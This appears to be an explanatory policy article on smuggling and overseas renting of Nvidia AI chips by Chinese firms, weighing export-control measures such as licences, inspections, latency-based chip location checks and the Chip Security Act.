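Nvidia's phrase fits its own business fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025. At the average of $34,000 a chip that Megaspeed paid, they would have cost about $9.5 billion, including other companies' parts. That is a little over 4 per cent of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue in its 2026 financial year, which covers nearly the same months. Nvidia had earlier compared some Chinese institutions' purchases with its total sales in a Reuters story republished as *Tech war*, calling them "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide".

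But $9.5 billion is about half the $19 billion of revenue that Nvidia attributed to China and Hong Kong in that financial year. Smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI computing power but at least a tenth of what Chinese companies can use.

Smuggling is even more important as a source of the best American chips inside China. Before October 2023, Chinese companies lawfully bought about 116,000 H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as the H100. Almost all the other American chips of that class in the country at the end of 2025 must have been smuggled. If smugglers brought in 250,000 H100-equivalents, they supplied about two-thirds of the total, and if they brought in 660,000, they supplied 85 per cent. The third view is therefore right that Chinese developers get much of their best computing power lawfully, but most of that lawful computing power is in other countries.

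Even with all these sources, China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Everything Chinese companies owned, smuggled or rented comes to about 3 million. Epoch AI thought smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to change the balance significantly.

### Which is more dangerous?

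Rented chips are a greater concern than smuggled ones for anyone worried about Chinese companies training leading models, because they come in large clusters that specialists have already connected, with warranties and Nvidia's support. Tencent rents 15,000 B200s, several times the best estimate of the number used in any Chinese training run known to have involved Blackwells, while nobody has confirmed a cluster of thousands of smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect the large Chinese technology companies to double their leased overseas data centre capacity between 2026 and 2029, according to Rogelberg.

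The argument for tolerating renting is that the United States can monitor and stop it. Tan explains that American law lets the government collect intelligence from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad, and thinks this is probably why Chinese firms prefer to rent in other countries. Washington can also threaten to cut off new chips to companies that rent them to Chinese firms. Moonshot abandoned its plan to rent Blackwells in Indonesia soon after BIS restricted remote access, which suggests that such pressure works on new deals. Nobody has a comparable way to recover servers already smuggled into China.

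But the government has made little use of this visibility so far. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, and a customer can hide behind a shell company or split its work between providers. BIS did not begin listing the countries where Chinese firms rent chips until August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The range of estimates for rented chips is about as wide, in absolute terms, as the range for smuggled ones, which suggests that renting is not easy to observe.

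Cutting off a tenant also does not take back any trained model it has already downloaded, which it can run in China on H20s or Huawei chips. If a government waits for a dangerous model before acting, the model may already be in China. Tan also notes that the United States can use the threat of a cutoff only once, because Chinese companies that lose access will rely more on their own country's chips.

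A weapons laboratory would not want a foreign cloud provider to know what it was doing, so for secret work, a few dozen smuggled servers could be more valuable than a much larger rented cluster. Some state-linked buyers have still been willing to rent. Tan mentions at least eleven such Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services.

Many commercial buyers can choose between smuggling chips and renting them abroad. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that smuggling had become harder, which was pushing Chinese companies to use chips abroad, according to OODA Loop. These buyers may return to smugglers if renting becomes harder. Seizing a shipment therefore reduces the computing power available to China by less than the seized chips would have provided, as long as the buyer can rent replacements.

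## What the evidence implies for export controls

Some people think the diversion of chips to China proves the export controls futile, and others think it proves the controls need tightening. Still others think the government should not burden honest companies over a threat nobody has measured.

### Are the controls futile?

The best evidence of how well the controls work is the price of smuggled servers. Epoch AI found that they can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, whereas a server would cost about the same in Shenzhen as in Singapore if smugglers could evade the controls easily. With this markup, a developer with enough money for 1,000 servers at the manufacturer's price gets only 500 to 670. The controls work rather like a tariff of 50 to 100 per cent, with the extra money going to smugglers instead of a government.

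The premium also limits the share of shipments that smugglers can lose. Suppose a broker buys servers at the manufacturer's price and sells them for m times as much, but loses a fraction q of shipments to police, customs officers or thieves. The broker breaks even when (1 − q) × m = 1, so q = 1 − 1/m. The break-even loss rate is a third if m is 1.5, and half if m is 2. Actual losses must be lower, because the premium also has to cover freight, false paperwork and some profit. Most of the servers that smugglers buy therefore probably reach customers, though at more than the manufacturer's price.

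Buyers also face drawbacks that the price doesn't reflect. They get no warranty and cannot be sure when the next lot will arrive. Uncertain delivery is a serious problem for anyone trying to assemble thousands of matching chips.

The argument that export controls are futile was stronger in 2024, because the premium over list price was small then. By June 2026, the price had risen to nearly double the list price. A worldwide shortage may explain some of that rise, since an American buyer who wanted a server immediately might also have paid more than list price, but enforcement probably explains part of it.

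The controls also seem to have kept sales far below what an open market would have produced. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in May 2025 that the Chinese market for AI chips would grow to nearly $50 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought in chips worth about $9.5 billion that year, roughly a fifth as much. The comparison is rough, because Kress was making a forecast and her company wanted looser rules.

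Whether the controls succeed depends on the buyer. A 50 to 100 per cent premium would matter to a company that wants 30,000 chips, and the company would struggle to find that many at any price. A weapons laboratory that wants 20 servers might pay $20 million instead of $10 million, which would hardly deter a large state. The argument that controls are futile is therefore fairly good for small military buyers.

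The price of smuggled servers should also show what happens when the government restricts renting. Tencent is renting chips in Japan for much less per chip than smugglers charge, so companies that can rent have little reason to buy smuggled ones. If the price jumps after the new limits on renting take full effect in February 2027, many tenants have probably turned to smugglers.

### New bans and old ones

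Nearly all the alleged smugglers broke existing rules. Zheng's group, the Supermicro defendants and Hao Global all knew, or allegedly knew, that the chips needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to November 2023, two and a half years before the agency saw a need to clarify it.

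Banning more kinds of chip can make smuggling worse. The halt to H20 sales in April 2025 sent some buyers to smugglers, and Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion from the halt, according to a Reuters report that CNAS cites. The ban may still have been worthwhile, because the H20 is good at running trained models. But it helps to distinguish measures that ban more sales from measures that make existing bans harder to evade.

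### Inspections

An inspector who chose which servers to check could have exposed the scheme at Company-1, the Bangkok firm in the Supermicro case. By mid-May 2025, at least $510 million of its $2.5 billion of servers, or about a fifth, had allegedly gone to China. If an inspector had then picked 20 serial numbers at random and asked to see those machines running, the chance of finding all 20 would have been about 1 per cent. The defendants' dummy servers would not have passed this check, because they did not work.

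In audits, surprise matters as well as random selection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, and argues that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the replicas allegedly prepared for the Commerce Department's visit in the Supermicro case support the point.

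More inspections would be cheap compared with the smuggling trade. The $179 million increase that Kessler requested for enforcement in 2026 is less than 2 per cent of the estimated value of the chips smuggled in 2025. A data centre operator that follows the rules would lose perhaps a day of a few employees' time. Gaining access is harder, because American officials need the consent of the host government or the owner to enter a building in Malaysia. BIS can make consent a condition of an export licence, but only where the sale needs one.

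### Sellers and their employees

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The duty continues after the sale. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, whoever holds the chips needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

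More diligence by compliance staff would help against a shell company with a co-working address, but it would help less against insiders. Supermicro's staff stopped shipments to Company-1 twice, and a co-founder allegedly worked to get them released. With more diligence, the staff might have stopped more shipments, but he might have worked to get those released too.

CNAS has two proposals that depend less on the seller's honesty. One would require companies to notify BIS whenever they export a controlled chip, re-ship it to another country or transfer its ownership. BIS could then compare an order with the buyer's electricity supply before the next order arrived. Every lawful sale would require the paperwork, but most sellers already have the information.

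The other proposal is to reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2011. At those rates, an informant in a smuggling case that led to a $200 million fine could receive $20 million to $60 million. A scheme with thousands of dummy servers needs warehouse workers, drivers and clerks, any of whom could report it, and it would be difficult for the smugglers to pay them all enough to keep quiet.

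Large rewards would also attract bad tips, and Kessler says his staff already have more leads than they can handle. CNAS therefore proposes letting private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty. Senators introduced a bill to create a whistleblower programme in April 2025, but it is not one of the three export-control bills now close to passing.

### Chips that report their location

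A trusted server can verify roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of total delay allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. In optical fibre, where light is slower, the limit is about 100 kilometres.

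If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in China, because the nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometres away and a reply from there would take at least 12.7 milliseconds. Relaying the message through another computer in Johor would not help a smuggler, because the signal would still have to travel to the chip and back.

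The method can show that a chip is not in China, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in China or from one in Johor on a congested network. Someone therefore has to follow up slow and missing replies.

The servers also have to be in the right places. Bangkok is about 1,400 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would be hard to distinguish from one in Hainan using a server in Singapore. A server in Bangkok would work much better, because the Chinese border is some 800 kilometres away and any answer within 5 milliseconds would rule China out. In Hanoi, only about 130 kilometres from the border, the limit would be under a millisecond, and the chip might need that long just to sign the message.

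Smugglers could try to extract a chip's secret key and put it in a computer in Johor, which would be difficult but perhaps not impossible for a well-funded state. They could more easily disconnect the chip, so the location check needs a penalty for failing to respond. CNAS suggests making regular proof of location a condition of importing chips, so an owner who could not provide it would have trouble buying more. This would do little to deter a shell company that never planned a second order. But when the company's chips stopped responding, investigators would still learn which seller to question about it, months or years earlier than they otherwise would.

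### Nvidia's software and the fear of back doors

Nvidia already has much of what this requires. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software, available first on Blackwell chips, that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The Fleet Intelligence software that Huang described to the Senate appears to be the same product. Because smugglers will not install optional software, it is useful mainly to honest owners who want to find missing equipment.

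The industry has been more doubtful in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that compulsory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's own product makes his account believable.

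A more serious objection is that a tracking feature could become a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to get into the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had none, and argued that building them would help hackers. Foreign customers may believe the regulator, or may dislike an American company knowing where their chips are.

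A chip can answer a signed message without software that can read a customer's data or switch the chip off, so Congress could require chips to answer without allowing those other functions. But any program that listens for outside messages gives hackers something to attack. The B300 servers that Lava found on China Telecom's network were visible because somebody had left monitoring software open without a password. An independent body could run the location servers and publish the code, which should reassure some buyers, though probably not the Chinese government.

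### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would not have to be tracking. On-site audits and other methods would also count, including, according to Newsroom America, statements from the companies themselves.

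The bill could therefore make a large difference or very little, depending on which option the Secretary chooses. A company's statement about where its chips are would not have stopped Company-1, which allegedly forged its leases. The bill also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate", which leaves the industry a lot of room to argue over what qualifies.

The act is close to becoming law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes it and two other export-control measures, and that Congress was on course to pass them within days of 9 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Nvidia, with help from the White House, got a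 similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's bill, but Huang's testimony has made that much harder to repeat.

Neither of the other two measures mainly targets smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Existing rules already block those sales, so the main effect would be to stop a president from trading them away in negotiations. The Match Act concerns chip-making equipment. Beijing condemned all three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

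### Licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is. The main exception is for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that sales to these companies need only monthly reports. The US government has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

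This rule would have applied to the largest alleged schemes. BIS would have had to review the order before Company-1 received its first server, and an official with no sales target would have had to accept that a small data centre in Bangkok needed billions of dollars of equipment. Officials can be fooled too, but a co-founder of Supermicro could not have lifted a BIS hold.

The list of countries is harder to defend. It includes Brazil, though none of the public criminal cases described here went through that country, and omits Japan, which appears in both the Taiwanese case and the new Supermicro indictment. BIS may have intelligence it has not published. Smugglers can also read the list and will presumably look for buyers elsewhere.

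The exception for American companies is another weakness. Hao Global was a Houston company, and Janford Realtor was a Florida company. A front company in Texas that claimed to be fitting out its own data centre in Johor would need no licence unless someone discovered that its real parent was Chinese.

Politics as well as evidence shaped the rule. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quotes a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who found this surprising. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that the rule came out as Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, and describes a Commerce Department "scrambling" to answer reports that it had ignored smuggling. Given that timing, the US may withdraw the rule as part of a deal with China.

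### Limits on renting

The same rule's limits on remote access would not have stopped any smuggling, because lawfully rented chips never go to China. The limits do affect the largest source of computing power for Chinese developers.

Tenants will probably try to get around the threshold of about 760 H100s. Splitting the work among unconnected providers would help little with training a large model but much more with running one.

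Supporters of renting object that tenants who lose access will buy Huawei chips, which Washington cannot cut off, or turn to smugglers. BIS has partly accepted this argument by reviewing applications case by case. The number of licences it grants will matter more than the wording of the rule, and it is too early to know how many it will grant.

### Which measure would have stopped which scheme?

The table shows how three of the measures would have applied to the main alleged schemes if location reports had been compulsory and inspectors had chosen which machines to check.

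| Scheme | Licences for the five countries | Location reports | Surprise inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-1, Thailand | Probably would have stopped it | Would have exposed it after the first shipments | Probably would have exposed it |
| Orders for Shao through a Japanese company | No effect, because Japan is not covered | Would have exposed any chips that reached China | Only if someone inspected the Japanese buyer |
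| Operation Gatekeeper, from the United States | Little effect, because the papers were false | Would have exposed it after arrival | Little effect, since some buyers claimed American customers |
| Janford Realtor's A100s | Possibly, unless it claimed the American exception | Doubtful for such old chips | Possibly |
| Taiwan's 74 B300 servers | At most the 50 that went through Indonesia | Would have exposed it after arrival | Possibly |
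| Data centres allegedly dismantled for DeepSeek | Depends on the country | Would have exposed it when the chips stopped answering | Only on a second visit |

Of the measures in the table, location reports do best overall, but they work only after chips have been diverted, and they would not have recovered any servers from China. They can help stop later shipments. Company-1's alleged purchases continued for long enough that an early warning could have prevented most of them. A licence requirement can stop the first shipment, but it also delays shipments to all other buyers.

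The diversion cases support tighter enforcement, but they give much less support to a longer list of banned chips. They also suggest that the government should not depend on any one measure, since each would have missed at least one of the schemes.

### What honest companies pay

Hsu has pleaded guilty to exporting chips to China, so the threat is real, and the argument that a speculative threat cannot justify burdens on lawful trade is partly out of date. Nobody knows the size of the threat to within a factor of about three. That uncertainty is a good reason to be careful with measures that would burden trade heavily, but a poor reason to reject lighter ones, especially inspections or location checks that would also reduce the uncertainty.

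The licence rule is probably the most expensive for companies outside China. Nvidia stopped shipping chips to Southeast Asia within days of it, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the cost. As a rough example, a data centre that orders 10,000 B200s at $40,000 each spends $400 million. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, a three-month wait for a licence costs about $20 million, not counting rent on an empty building or lost customers.

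Host governments also have to help enforce the rule, and they may not be able to. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling because they lacked proper records of who was buying chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He has asked Washington for the names. It seems unfair for Washington to threaten a country with penalties for tolerating evasion while holding the records that country would need to prevent it. CNAS's proposed notifications would give BIS information it could share with host governments.

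The limits on renting put more money at risk. Tencent's contract is worth about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, contracts for the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent would be worth about $32 billion. The real loss should be much smaller, because older chips rent for less, some of the data centres are in the United States, other tenants may take the space and BIS will presumably grant some licences. But the loss could ruin a Malaysian company that built a data centre around one Chinese tenant, on terms its lawyers had told it were legal.

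Compulsory location checks would cost much less if Nvidia's existing software is adequate. The chip industry fears that they would still reduce its exports. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis argue that reliable checks would instead speed up licences and increase sales, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report. All three develop tracking technology and would profit from the law. Their argument is still sensible, at least for the five countries. An official deciding whether to license 10,000 chips for Johor would have more reason to agree if daily checks could prove that every chip was still there.

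The last objection is that strict controls help China's own chipmakers by giving them customers. Huang has long argued that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. If so, stopping smugglers would also help Huawei, since each smuggled server is one that Huawei did not sell. But Huawei's main problem for now is making enough chips, which more orders won't quickly solve. Beijing has also restricted imports of the H20 and H200 when Washington was willing to allow them, so it evidently intends to replace American chips whatever the United States does. Over ten years, the extra revenue and experience could still help Huawei a good deal, but there is little evidence yet of how much.
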